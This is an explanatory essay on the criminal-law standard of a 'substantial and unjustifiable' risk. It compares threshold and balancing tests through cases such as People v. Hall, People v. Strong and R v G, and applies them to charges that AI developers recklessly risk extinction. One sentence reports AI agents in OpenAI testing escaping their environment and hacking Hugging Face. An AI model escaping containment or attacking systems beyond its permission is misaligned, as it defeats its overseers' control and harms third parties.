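# When is a small chance of catastrophe a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk?

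## What does it mean to call a risk "substantial and unjustifiable"?

In criminal law, recklessness is knowingly taking a risk that it is seriously wrong to take. The usual American definition uses the phrase "substantial and unjustifiable" risk, and courts apply it to fast drivers and to people who fool around with guns. In the last few years, critics have accused companies that build advanced artificial intelligence of recklessness, arguing that the technology might cause human extinction. The chance of that may be small, but nobody knows how small, and the companies promise enormous benefits. Lawyers, decision theorists and writers on AI policy disagree about how to judge such a risk.

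The phrase "substantial and unjustifiable" has to distinguish between cases like these two. A surgeon operates on a patient who will die without the operation and will probably die from it. A man loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at an acquaintance's head and pulls the trigger for fun. The patient is much more likely to die than the acquaintance, whose chance of death is one in six. Yet the surgeon acts properly, and the man with the revolver is reckless even if the gun doesn't fire.

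The surgeon example comes from a 1955 comment by the Reporter, or chief drafter, of the Model Penal Code. The passage also appears in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*. The revolver example comes from *People v. Hall*, a 2000 Colorado Supreme Court decision that Simons (2022) quotes at length in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*

### The definition, phrase by phrase

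The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, adopted the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. The foreword to the institute's official text, *Model Penal Code* (1985), lists thirty-four state codes from the two decades after its adoption that drew on it at least in part.

Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that a material element of the offense exists or will result from his conduct. A material element is, roughly, one of the facts that make up the crime; in manslaughter, the important one is a death. The risk must be "of such a nature and degree" that, given "the nature and purpose of the actor's conduct" and the circumstances he knows about, disregarding it is "a gross deviation from the standard of conduct" of a law-abiding person in his position.

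"Consciously disregards" means that the person saw the risk and went ahead. Simons reads the official commentary as requiring the person to be aware that the risk is substantial, but not that it is unjustifiable. He imagines a speeding driver who sees a pedestrian and tells his passenger that he can probably avoid the man and that the risk is worth taking anyway. A jury could easily find that this driver knew of a substantial risk, and his opinion that it was worth taking is no defense.

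"Substantial" is harder to define. Everyone who drives to work knowingly puts strangers at some risk, and the word keeps such ordinary risks from being treated as crimes. But one could equally say that commuting is useful enough to justify them, so the two words overlap. The drafters gave no figure, and according to the Hawaii commentary, it is impossible to be precise about which risks count. A risk can be substantial at well below even odds. In a 2023 arson case, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that malice in arson involves disregarding a likelihood of damage, whereas a reckless risk, in the Supreme Court's words, "need not come anywhere close to a likelihood". A one-in-six chance of death is enough. The wording does not settle whether one in a thousand would be, or whether the answer changes with the size of the harm.

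The Reporter used the example of the surgeon to explain "unjustifiable". He argued that a person with a proper purpose may create even a very large risk without being reckless. The operation is "very likely to be fatal", but the surgeon reasonably thinks that the patient has no safer chance. If a readily available drug cured most people with the same disease, the operation would be indefensible, even though its purpose and death rate were the same. Whether a risk is justified therefore depends on the person's alternatives as well as their purpose.

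The second sentence of the definition lists what jurors should weigh. The Code does not define "nature" or "degree," but they are naturally read as the kind of harm and its size or likelihood. The man with the revolver loses on "purpose," because a moment's amusement is a very poor reason to take a one-in-six chance of killing someone.

The drafters admitted that they had no formula for the judgment that follows the weighing. The Reporter conceded that any statement of the standard ultimately begs the question, and that a jury has to look at the conduct and decide whether to condemn it. The drafters put that decision to the jury in the words "gross deviation," which mean that a slight misjudgment, of the sort that might lose someone a civil suit, is not enough for a crime.

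Under the model instruction in New Jersey Courts' *Reckless Manslaughter* (2004), jurors first decide whether the defendant was aware of a risk of causing death and disregarded it. If so, they decide whether that risk was substantial and unjustifiable. They consider the nature and purpose of the conduct and what the defendant knew, and ask whether disregarding the risk was a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would have done. Jurors decide "substantial" and "unjustifiable" together, without a separate finding that the risk was large enough.

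Recklessness is the third of the Code's four levels of culpability, below purpose and knowledge and above negligence. A man who fires the revolver because he wants his victim dead acts purposely, however few rounds it holds. If he is indifferent to the death but practically certain of it because every chamber is loaded, he acts knowingly. If he knows there is one round in the six chambers and has no wish to kill, he is reckless. If it never occurs to him that the gun might be loaded, though it should have, he is at most negligent.

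In a 2023 passage quoted in Ballotpedia's *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court placed purpose and knowledge close together on this scale and recklessness further away, because a reckless person shows too little concern about a risk rather than being aware that harm is coming. The Court still considers recklessness morally culpable. Recklessness is also the minimum mental state required for many crimes, so it often makes the difference between acquittal and conviction, as Treiman (1981) observed in *Recklessness and the Model Penal Code*.

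### Probability, severity and expected value

To compare the two cases more exactly, suppose the operation kills four patients in five, a survivor lives another twenty years, and without it the patient will die within the week. Suppose also that the man facing the revolver would live another forty years if he were not shot.

The probability of death is then 0.8 in the first case and about 0.17 in the second. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, measured crudely here in years of life lost. Expected value combines probability and severity by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The operation has an expected value of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4 years of life gained, compared with roughly nothing for leaving the patient alone. Pulling the trigger has an expected value of 5/6 × 0 + 1/6 × (−40), a loss of about 6.7 years, and the only benefit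 is one man's fun. These results match the ordinary verdict, even though death is nearly five times as probable in the operating room. The calculation leaves out some things that most people would mention, such as the patient's consent.

The one in six comes from counting chambers, and a surgeon's four in five might come from hospital records. Often there is nothing to count, and the probability is instead a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim. People can have credences about events that have never happened, and two well-informed people can have very different ones. The figures that researchers give for the chance of extinction from AI are all credences.

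A risk of extinction can be very improbable and still extremely severe. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive is a smaller probability than risks most drivers accept every year, but it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, the same as 48,000 rounds of the revolver game. The same calculation also makes the expected benefits large if the technology would cure diseases for billions of people.

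### Recklessness as a charge against AI developers

Both of the opening cases have been used in the argument about AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a standard textbook on AI, said in February 2026 that governments are failing in their duty when they let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers the comparison with surgery.

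Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, described the rush to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as "gambling with our lives" (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online supplement to a book on extinction from AI, calls even the more careful developers reckless, referring to Anthropic.

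The revolver comparison is persuasive in large part because several estimates by people in the field are not far from one in six. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some of them. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio spoke in 2023 of a 20 percent probability that AI turns out catastrophic, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. These estimates cover more than extinction, since a civilization can collapse and leave survivors.

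Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, a level Nanda called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, a minority, 38 percent, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, assuming that AI eventually outperforms people at every task.

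Calling the risk of an AI catastrophe "substantial and unjustifiable" is weak as a legal accusation for now. Laws against reckless endangerment do not require a death, which matters because nobody would be left to prosecute after an extinction. But according to *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a post by a non-lawyer who would like to see such a case brought, the bar in the United States looks high, and cases are easier to make about dangers that resemble ones that have already killed people. The post predicts that a case over AI would be highly unusual but could be won if the facts about AI and its risks were widely known and acknowledged. Existing law fits poorly even with harm that AI has already done. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable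 Harm*, found no criminal offense that squarely covered the episode, partly because criminal law generally requires a human with a guilty mind.

People who call AI developers reckless are therefore mostly making a moral charge. The legal definition is still useful because it replaces an insult with claims that people can argue about separately. The accuser has to show that the developers knew of the danger, that it was large enough to matter, and that their reasons for taking the risk fall far short of justifying it. A developer might answer that the danger is negligible or, as the surgeon would, that it is serious but every alternative is worse. Evidence against one of these defenses may not refute the other.

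The strength of each defense depends on whether "substantial" and "unjustifiable" set two tests or one, and lawyers disagree about that. Under a threshold test, a risk must be big enough before its benefits are considered. Under a balancing test, probability, severity and benefit are weighed together, with no minimum for any of them. The two tests can treat a risk of human extinction differently when its probability is small or unknown and its claimed benefits are very large. Suppose a developer puts the chance of extinction at one in 100,000. If the threshold is a probability of 1 percent, the risk is not substantial and he need not mention benefits at all. Under a balancing test, he has to show that the benefits justify the risk, but if they are large enough he might succeed even if the chance were one in ten.

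## Are "substantial" and "unjustifiable" two tests or one?

The Model Penal Code joins "substantial" and "unjustifiable" with an "and", which seems to create two requirements, but it is less clear whether jurors can apply one without the other. Simons (2003) found two ways to read the definition and evidence for both in the drafters' commentary.

### A fixed minimum or a movable one

On one reading, "substantial" sets a fixed minimum probability, whatever the harm and whatever the reason for taking the risk. Simons uses 5 percent as an illustration. At that threshold, a man who hits someone is reckless about injuring him only if he knows of at least a 5 percent chance of injury, and reckless about killing him only if he knows of at least a 5 percent chance of death. A shopkeeper who sells beer to a teenager is reckless about the customer's age only if he sees at least a 5 percent chance that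 the customer is under age. The Code already treats knowledge this way, because a person's motives don't change the standard of practical certainty.

On the other reading, the minimum probability varies with the circumstances. It might fall as the conduct becomes harder to justify, so that even a tiny chance of death is enough when the person has no decent reason for taking it. Simons suggests the examples of a man who drag-races on what he reasonably thinks is an abandoned parking lot and another who fires a gun into the air to frighten somebody. The minimum might also fall as the harm becomes graver. A 1 percent chance of death could then be substantial, while a chance of injury would have to be at least 10 percent.

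The evidence for a fixed minimum is that, in the commentary, the drafters wrote that a person must be aware of a substantial risk, but never that the person must be aware that the risk is unjustifiable. That difference makes most sense if a risk can be judged substantial separately from whether it is justified. If the necessary size of a risk depended on how bad the reasons for taking it were, nobody could know that a risk was substantial without also judging the reasons.

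The evidence for a movable minimum is one footnote, in which the drafters wrote that less substantial risks might suffice for liability "if there is no pretense of any ..." for running them. Simons takes this to suggest that substantiality depends partly on justification. The support is thin, because the drafters wrote only "might" and because a less substantial risk can still be a substantial one. Under a fixed minimum of 5 percent, a 6 percent chance of killing someone could be enough to convict a man who took it for fun but not a man who had a fairly good reason, and the footnote may mean no more than that. Simons concludes that it is unclear which reading the drafters wanted.

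### Alexander's roulette machine

The best-known argument against a fixed minimum comes from the legal theorist Larry Alexander. In *Insufficient concern* (2000), he imagined a Russian roulette machine that is extremely unlikely to kill, and someone who deliberately uses it on an unwilling victim. Suppose the chance of death is one in a million and the user wants only a thrill. The user would still not be reckless under any fixed minimum that a legislature might plausibly choose.

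Alexander thinks this result is wrong. Adding chambers to a revolver makes the game less dangerous, but it never gives the player a reason to point the gun at someone. The surgeon may properly take a very large risk. If a tiny risk can be wrong and a huge one right, then whether a risk is justified depends on how it compares with the reasons for taking it, not on its probability alone. Alexander therefore proposes a sliding scale that doesn't require the person to be aware of a "substantial" risk. He later developed the idea with Kimberly Kessler Ferzan as part of a larger claim that all criminal culpability is a form of recklessness. In their chapter *The Essence of Culpability* (2009), they argue that the substantiality requirement is not independent of the justifiability requirement.

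Joshua Dressler, who wrote a standard criminal law treatise, replied to Alexander's original article in *Does one mens rea fit all?* (2000). He would define recklessness "in terms of risk-taking that is substantially or grossly unjustifiable". This moves "substantial" from the risk to the lack of justification, so his definition has no obvious minimum probability either. A small risk could qualify if the reasons for taking it were bad enough.

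Dressler and Alexander disagree more sharply about what state of mind the prosecution must prove. Dressler would require proof that the defendant was aware that the risk was very likely unjustifiable. Alexander would not excuse defendants for believing that their risks were worth taking, and Simons agrees. Otherwise, the people who most overestimated the value of their own projects would have the best defense.

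### Three structures

The disagreement is easier to see with a few symbols. Let *p* be the probability of the harm as the person sees it, and *s* its severity, counted here in deaths. Let *b* be the expected value of the benefits over the best alternative, counted in lives so that the two sides are comparable. The weighing goes against the person when *p* × *s* is much larger than *b*. "Much" stands in for the Code's "gross deviation". There are then three ways to put the definition together:

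- **A. Minimum probability, then weighing.** The person is reckless if *p* reaches a fixed figure and *p* × *s* is much larger than *b*.
- **B. Minimum of probability and severity combined, then weighing.** The person is reckless if *p* × *s* reaches a fixed figure and is also much larger than *b*.
- **C. Weighing only.** The person is reckless if *p* × *s* is much larger than *b*.

A, Simons's fixed minimum, and B are threshold tests, while C, Alexander's sliding scale, is a balancing test. A minimum that falls as the harm gets worse is a version of B. A minimum that falls as the reasons get worse becomes C if it can fall to zero, because it then exempts nobody who would fail the balancing test.

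The table uses 5 percent as the minimum for A. For B it uses a 1 percent chance of one death, or 0.01 expected deaths, the figure from Simons's example of a movable minimum. The surgeon loses four patients in five, as before. I assume a short car trip has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone. Extinction would kill eight billion people.

| Case | Probability | Expected deaths | A: minimum probability, then weighing | B: combined minimum, then weighing | C: weighing only |
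|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-six roulette for fun | 17% | 0.17 | Reckless | Reckless | Reckless |
| One-in-a-million roulette for fun | 0.0001% | 0.000001 | Not reckless (below minimum) | Not reckless (below minimum) | Reckless, if fun counts for almost nothing |
| Surgeon's last-chance operation | 80% | 0.8 | Not reckless (justified) | Not reckless (justified) | Not reckless (justified) |
| Ordinary driving | 0.00001% | 0.0000001 | Not reckless (below minimum) | Not reckless (below minimum) | Not reckless (justified) |
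| 1% chance of extinction for a large benefit | 1% | 80 million | Not reckless (below minimum) | Depends on the benefit | Depends on the benefit |

A is C with an extra condition, that the probability be at least 5 percent. When that condition is met, A and C require the same weighing. Below 5 percent, nobody is reckless under A, but anyone with bad enough reasons is still reckless under C. Everyone who is reckless under A is therefore also reckless under C, and the two can disagree only about risks below 5 percent. The usual illustrations of the Code's phrase are the surgeon, the commuter and the man with the six-shot revolver, and they can't help anyone choose between A and C because the two agree on all three.

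One-in-a-million roulette is a harder case for C than Alexander's example suggests. If the victim would otherwise live another forty years, each use of the machine shortens his life by about 21 minutes on average. The game is no more dangerous than ten of the car trips in the table. Someone who counted the player's amusement like any other benefit might conclude that it outweighed the risk, especially with a big audience. To reach the verdict Alexander wants, one has to say that such amusement counts for little or nothing, or that something other than risk and benefit matters.

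Whether a risk is justifiable may depend partly on consent. In *Crime and Culpability*, Alexander and Ferzan describe Deborah, who drives carefully but gets only the slightest enjoyment from it, and suggest that whether her driving is justifiable is a close case. In *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, his 2010 review of the book, Simons thinks it is justifiable if other drivers and pedestrians would not object to safe driving for slight reasons. People would be much less likely to accept the danger from someone walking around with a loaded gun strapped to her back, even if it were no greater, and nobody agrees to be the target of the roulette machine.

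For extinction, B and C are practically the same test. Any chance of killing eight billion people above about one in 800 billion meets a minimum of 0.01 expected deaths. If the minimum were one expected death, any chance above one in eight billion would still meet it. The important choice is therefore whether to set a minimum probability that doesn't depend on severity. The level of that minimum also matters, because lowering it from 5 percent to 1 percent would require the developer in the table to defend the benefits. Nothing in the Code favors one figure over the other.

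Whether a risk meets a minimum probability also depends on how one describes the harm. A technology with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone may have a much larger chance of killing at least one person, and one death is enough for manslaughter. Described that way, the risk easily passes the 5 percent minimum. The risk of building a large bridge might pass it too, and the law tolerates that risk because bridges are useful. A prosecutor could then argue that the weighing should include all the possible deaths, even the small chance of extinction that the minimum would otherwise have excluded.

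None of the three structures removes the vagueness of "much larger". Suppose an AI system's benefits were worth 70 million lives, against 80 million expected deaths from a 1 percent chance of extinction. In proportion, the loss exceeds the gain by about a seventh, which seems like a slight misjudgment. In absolute terms, the developer has accepted a net expected loss of ten million lives. In one-in-a-million roulette, the expected harm may be many times the benefit, but the absolute difference is tiny. Someone who wants to condemn both cannot use either measure alone. Dressler's "grossly unjustifiable" is vague in the same way.

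### What a separate minimum is good for

If the law published a minimum probability, people could know in advance what they may do. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, distinguishes between rules that guide the public's behavior and rules that courts use afterwards to decide whether someone deserves punishment. A published minimum would be the first kind. Someone who knew his risk was below it could go ahead without guessing what jurors would think of his reasons.

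The Code publishes no figure, however, and Robinson complains that its definition of recklessness does little to guide conduct. A verdict depends on what the defendant knew and why he acted, so it doesn't tell the next person whether to avoid the same risk. Robinson's own account of which risks the criminal law prohibits sets no minimum probability. The less probable the harm, the more serious it must be before the law punishes people for risking it, and the benefits count as well. The same dynamite blast may be acceptable to build a hospital but not to entertain an explosives club. Robinson wants codes at least to tell citizens to consider these factors, which would give some notice without a threshold.

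Lawyers resist numerical thresholds even when the test is entirely about probability. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Definitions of recklessness* describes an Australian test under which a person must foresee that harm will probably occur. It warns against reading "probably" as a statistical probability such as more than 50 percent.

Requiring a minimum level of risk could also restrain juries. In Simons's review, a man named Franklin walks through a crowd only because he hopes someone will bump into him and get hurt. His walk is a crime under Alexander and Ferzan's theory because he knowingly creates a risk for no good reason. Another of their characters, Frankie, drives carefully to the house of a woman she means to murder. They consider the drive reckless, and Simons agrees, but he adds that it would probably be justifiable if she dropped a friend at the store on the way. Without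 a minimum, jurors would have to draw distinctions like this in every case about a small risk. Simons also objects that Alexander and Ferzan's sample jury instruction gives no guidance on which reasons justify a risk. They accept that juries need some limits, and suggest that legislatures could assign weights to different interests and reasons.

If "substantial" requires a minimum probability, Franklin and Frankie are not reckless and nobody has to examine their errands, but the man with the roulette machine isn't reckless either. A minimum may also do little to restrain jurors who, under instructions like New Jersey's, decide "substantial" and "unjustifiable" together. The "gross deviation" requirement already gives them a reason to acquit in trivial cases.

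The strongest argument for a separate minimum is that it settles what the person must be aware of. As the speeding driver example showed, he has to know that the risk is substantial, but he doesn't have to think it unjustifiable. Simons, following *Recklessness and the Model Penal Code*, thinks it very likely that he must recognize the size of the risk and not just the facts that create it. He doesn't need to have the word "substantial" in mind. If knowing the facts were enough, a driver who knew his speed and saw the pedestrian, but never thought about hitting him, could be reckless, which would bring recklessness much closer to negligence.

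Under A this requirement is straightforward, because the driver must believe that the chance of a collision is at least 5 percent. It is harder to apply if the minimum varies with the driver's reasons. He could then know that his risk was big enough only by knowing that his reasons were bad enough, and the Code disregards his opinion of his reasons. C avoids this problem by requiring only that he know of some risk, which jurors then weigh at the size he believed it to be. Drafters can also separate the requirements in the text. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Third Draft of Report 2* puts awareness of a substantial risk in its own clause.

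### People who think the risk is tiny

Lawyers usually say that reckless people are aware of the danger and negligent people are not. A motorist who lights a cigarette while filling his car with petrol has probably not thought about an explosion. He is negligent at most, according to the Attorney-General's Department's commentary on Australia's criminal code. But some people do think about the danger and decide that it is tiny. Simons imagines a speeding driver who is supremely confident in his skill at avoiding a collision.

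Under A this driver is not reckless, because he isn't aware of a substantial risk. He is negligent if his low estimate of the risk was unreasonable, although the drafters wrote that negligence involves no state of awareness, and he was aware of some risk. If his estimate was reasonable, he is not negligent either. So if the crime requires recklessness, an unreasonably low estimate can be enough to acquit him.

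Simons illustrates the difficulty with a New York killing. In January 1972 Robert Strong, who led a religious sect in Rochester, stuck three knives and a hatchet into the chest of a recent recruit, Kenneth Goings. Strong claimed he could stop a follower's heartbeat and breathing and then stab him without hurting him. He said he had performed the ceremony countless times over forty years with no injuries. Goings died, and a jury convicted Strong of manslaughter in the second degree, which requires recklessness. The trial judge had refused to let the jury consider the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide.

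New York's highest court voted six to one to order a new trial. Jasen (1975), in *People v. Strong*, wrote for the majority that jurors did not have to believe in Strong's powers to find that he "did not in fact perceive any risk of harm". Strong's word alone would not have been enough, but Jasen also relied on testimony that Goings had volunteered and seen no danger, and that a follower had watched the ceremony succeed before.

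Judge Gabrielli dissented, arguing that Strong's belief in his powers had led him to disregard a risk he knew about. Just before the stabbing, Goings had said "No, father", and Strong had told him it would be all right. Gabrielli compared Strong to an archer who is sure he can shoot an apple off someone's head but kills the person, and he called such an archer "unquestionably reckless".

*People v. Strong* only partly fits the problem Simons describes, since the majority thought Strong might have seen no risk at all. The archer fits it better because he presumably knows he could miss. If he has made the shot a thousand times and thinks he has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the man, he is not reckless under a 5 percent minimum, but he is under C, because splitting an apple is a very poor reason to take even that chance. Anyone who shares Gabrielli's certainty about the archer without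 asking what the odds are has a reason to reject a fixed minimum or to set it very low.

Other courts have split in a similar way, according to Simons. In 1997 an Arizona court held that a boy who thought he could ride a shopping cart on two wheels through a busy parking lot without hitting a car was not consciously aware of the risk of damage. In a 1981 Texas case, a woman challenged the defendant to draw a loaded gun before she could flip open a knife. The court upheld a conviction for reckless manslaughter, and Simons reads its opinion as treating the defendant's own estimate of the danger as irrelevant.

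An AI developer who has considered the risk of extinction and sincerely estimates it at one in ten million is in the same position as the confident driver. If the true chance is far higher and he should have known it, his error is relevant to negligence, not recklessness, under both A and C, because jurors judge recklessness by the risk as he saw it.

### Dropping "substantial"

In 2003, Simons suggested deleting "substantial" from the definition, so that a person would be reckless if he consciously disregarded "a risk" that was unjustifiable. Simons admits that this might be less precise than a fixed minimum. But it would still require that the person knew of some risk and that jurors made a broad judgment about his culpability in taking it, which is what the drafters cared about. The confident driver could then be reckless, since he knew there was a chance of a collision.

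In a 2010 review, Simons suggested that the Code could instead keep its minimum and add that a person with an especially unjustifiable reason may not impose even a smaller risk. To show how much a bad reason can matter, Simons describes a courier who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that his suitcase contains illegal drugs, and who avoids checking because he wants to stay in the gang and share its profits. Simons considers him roughly as culpable as a courier who is 90 percent sure, but thinks he would be much less culpable if he took the same chance out of friendship for someone he admired.

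Either change would make the man with the roulette machine reckless, but they differ on extinction. A developer who hopes to cure diseases does not have an especially bad reason, so the exception wouldn't apply to him, and under a 5 percent minimum he still wouldn't be reckless for taking a 1 percent chance of extinction. The 80 million expected deaths would make no difference, because the exception depends on his reason and not on the severity of the harm. The drafters' footnote about risks with "no pretense" of justification wouldn't apply to him either. He would have to defend the risk only if the law dropped the minimum, set it at 1 percent or lower, or lowered it for more severe harms.

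## What do criminal codes and courts require?

Some courts and legislatures have made changes of this kind. Colorado's highest court lowers the minimum probability for graver harms, while Maine and England have no minimum. Other codes keep a minimum, and Ohio's is so high that even the risk taken by the man with the revolver might fall below it.

### The skier at Vail

Nathan Hall, a lift operator at the Vail ski resort, had raced for his high school team. On April 20, 1997, he skied down the mountain after his shift. A local judge and expert skier who was on the slope later testified that Hall passed him at about three times his own speed. Hall was heading straight down over the bumps, leaning back with his ski tips in the air and his arms out for balance. He flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. His ski hit Allen Cobb below the right ear and killed him. It broke the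 thickest part of Cobb's skull, an injury that the coroner associated with people thrown from moving cars.

Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter in Colorado, whose statute uses the Model Penal Code's phrase "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. At a preliminary hearing, they needed only enough evidence for a reasonable person to entertain the belief that he had been reckless. The county court dismissed the charge anyway, because it did not think skiing too fast for the conditions was dangerous enough. A district court agreed and held that a risk of death is substantial only if death is "at least more likely than not". Under that rule, it would not be reckless to play Russian roulette on another person with a one-in-six chance of killing them.

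The Colorado Supreme Court rejected the district court's rule in *People v. Hall* (2000). Justice Bender wrote that a risk can be substantial even when the chance of harm is well below 50 percent, and that courts must consider both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. He quoted a footnote from *State v. Standiford*, a 1988 Utah decision: "If the potential of a risk is death, that risk is always serious." The Utah court inferred that "only some likelihood" of death might be enough for most people to call a risk substantial and unjustifiable. Bender added that a fairly high chance of a very minor harm is probably not a substantial risk.

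The two courts also described Hall's conduct differently. The district court had asked about "skiing too fast for the conditions", which rarely kills anyone. Bender asked about skiing as Hall did, out of control for a considerable distance and too fast to avoid anybody. A detective knew of only two other deaths from collisions between skiers at Vail in eleven years, but a reasonable person could conclude that Hall was skiing in the way that leads to them. Bender compared Hall's case to one in Connecticut, where the defendant had wired a 120-volt heater into a 240-volt circuit, although installing a heater is normally safe.

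The court treated justification as a separate question, which depended on the nature and purpose of the conduct. Hall was serving "no direct interest other than his own enjoyment". Colorado's definition of recklessness does not contain the words "gross deviation", but the court read that requirement into it, drawing on the Model Penal Code and New York's code. To decide what a careful skier would have done, it looked to a state law that puts the main duty of avoiding collisions on the uphill skier.

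The court sent the case back for trial, although it thought the risk of killing someone was "probably slight". The jury convicted Hall of the lesser offense of criminally negligent homicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*, he received 90 days in jail and three years' probation and had to pay $18,000 to Cobb's family. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2002.

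In Colorado, criminal negligence requires the same substantial and unjustifiable risk as recklessness. The only difference is that a negligent defendant failed to notice the risk. If the jurors followed the law, they decided that a slight chance of killing someone was substantial and unjustifiable, but doubted that Hall was aware of it. Juries sometimes compromise, though, so these jurors may have reasoned differently.

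### Counting severity twice

Under *Hall*, the severity of the possible harm helps determine whether a risk is substantial. It also affects whether the risk was justified, because jurors weigh the purpose of the conduct against "how substantial the risk is".

*Hall* is an example of structure B, in which a risk must meet a minimum that combines probability and severity before it is weighed. Counting severity in both steps does not give a death twice its proper weight. A death has the same value in each step, and counting severity in the minimum only allows improbable but terrible risks to reach the weighing. But a juror would wrongly count the death twice if he found a risk substantial because death is so grave and then treated that finding as a further point against the defendant.

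The minimum of "only some likelihood" still excludes some risks of death. Every car trip carries some chance of killing someone, but according to Bender, driving a car does not by its nature involve a substantial risk of killing others, whereas driving a truck without adequate brakes may.

*Hall* was about a single death, so applying it to extinction is an extrapolation. But if a slight chance of killing one skier is substantial because death is so serious, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would seem to be substantial too. A developer who knowingly took that chance would have to justify it.

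### Other wordings

State legislatures rarely copied the Model Penal Code's definition in full. In a 2017 draft, the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission counted twenty states, including Colorado, that leave out the instruction to consider the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the person. Other changes directly affect how large the risk must be.

Ohio's code is the furthest from *Hall*. The Ohio Revised Code's *General provisions definitions* defines a "risk" as a significant possibility, as opposed to a remote one, and a "substantial risk" as a strong possibility, as opposed to a remote or significant one. Neither definition mentions how bad the harm would be. *Degrees of culpability attached to mental states* (2015), which defines recklessness, adds another requirement about probability, that the person disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk that his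 conduct "is likely to cause" the result. Taken literally, the two sections together require a strong possibility that the conduct is likely to cause the result.

A prosecutor in Ohio would have to persuade jurors that a one-in-six chance is "substantial and unjustifiable". A 1 percent chance of extinction would probably be too remote to count as a "risk" at all. Ohio's test is structure A, with adjectives instead of a number. The legislature apparently raised the minimum risk when it adopted this wording in 2015. Under the Ohio Revised Code's earlier wording, a reckless person was one who "perversely disregards a known risk", which seems to have required only a significant possibility that harm was likely.

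Maine's definition of recklessness uses neither "substantial" nor "unjustifiable". Under the Maine Criminal Code's *Definitions of culpable states of mind*, a person is reckless about a result if he consciously disregards "a risk" that his conduct will cause it and if doing so is a gross deviation from what a reasonable and prudent person would do. Jurors consider the nature and purpose of his conduct and what he knew. This is structure C, and it is close to Simons's suggestion, which was to delete "substantial" but keep "unjustifiable". Maine jurors could convict the man with the one-in-a-million roulette machine if they thought his reasons were bad enough.

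The D.C. commission did the reverse of what Simons suggested, keeping "substantial" and dropping "unjustifiable". Under its draft, a person is reckless if he is aware of a substantial risk and his conduct "grossly deviates" from the care a reasonable person would take. The commission reasoned that jurors who find a gross deviation have already found the conduct unjustifiable. In close cases, jurors would consider how severe and how likely the harm was and how aware of it the person was. They would also consider how far the conduct was meant to serve legitimate social interests, how likely it was to serve them, and whether something beyond the person's control made it harder for him to take proper care of others.

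Severity therefore matters to the weighing in the D.C. draft, but it does not seem to matter to whether a risk is "substantial". The commission illustrated that term with a driver who runs a red light aware of a "meaningful likelihood" of hitting a pedestrian. The example suggests structure A with a fairly low minimum, though a court could read "substantial" as Colorado's court did.

In discussing murder, the commission came close to Alexander's argument against any minimum. The District's courts had described the most serious kind of recklessness, which can support a murder conviction, as disregard of an "extreme" risk of death. The commission objected that if "extreme" meant extremely probable, some people who plainly deserve conviction would escape it because death was unlikely, and it cited Alexander on risks taken for insufficient or misanthropic reasons. Russian roulette was among the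 courts' examples of such murders. The commission proposed to identify these cases by an "extreme deviation" from reasonable care. But it still required awareness of a substantial risk, so the man with the one-in-a-million machine might not be guilty of any crime.

The commission kept "substantial risk" and "gross deviation" in its *Recommendations for the Council and Mayor* (2021). The D.C. Council enacted a revised criminal code in January 2023, but Congress blocked it two months later with *Public Law 118-1* (2023).

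Australia's federal Criminal Code separates the requirements more clearly than any of these. Under section 5.4, a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a substantial risk that it will occur and if taking that risk is unjustifiable in the circumstances known to him. He does not have to be aware that the risk is unjustifiable, and Simons reads the Model Penal Code the same way. The section does not require a gross deviation. It also does not define "substantial", so the courts must choose between A and B.

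### England after R v G

In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out on the concrete. It spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The law then allowed people to be found reckless about damaging property even if they hadn't thought about the danger, as long as it would have been obvious to an ordinary person. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, abandoned that rule and quashed the boys' convictions. It adopted a definition from a 1989 draft criminal code. A person is now reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk.

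R. A. Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* explains that applying the draft code's words means comparing the disvalue of the risk, which depends on how serious and how probable the harm is, with the positive value of the action. This is close to a formal statement of structure C. Taking even a small risk of a minor injury may be reckless if the action does no greater or more certain good.

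English lawyers had reached a similar position before the draft code. In *The unresolved problem of recklessness*, the criminal law scholar Glanville Williams argued that a prosecutor generally has to show only that the defendant knew he was creating a very small risk. Williams rejected the Model Penal Code's requirement of substantiality as a matter of principle, because he thought that knowingly creating even a small risk to others is usually unjustified. In one of his examples, a man wrenched a gas meter from its pipe in a cellar to steal the coins, and gas seeped into the house next door, where a sleeping neighbor breathed it in. The act had no social value, so Williams thought it would be enough if the man had realized there was a very small danger. Williams would require a larger risk if the conduct had some value, but even then he would allow the defendant little latitude.

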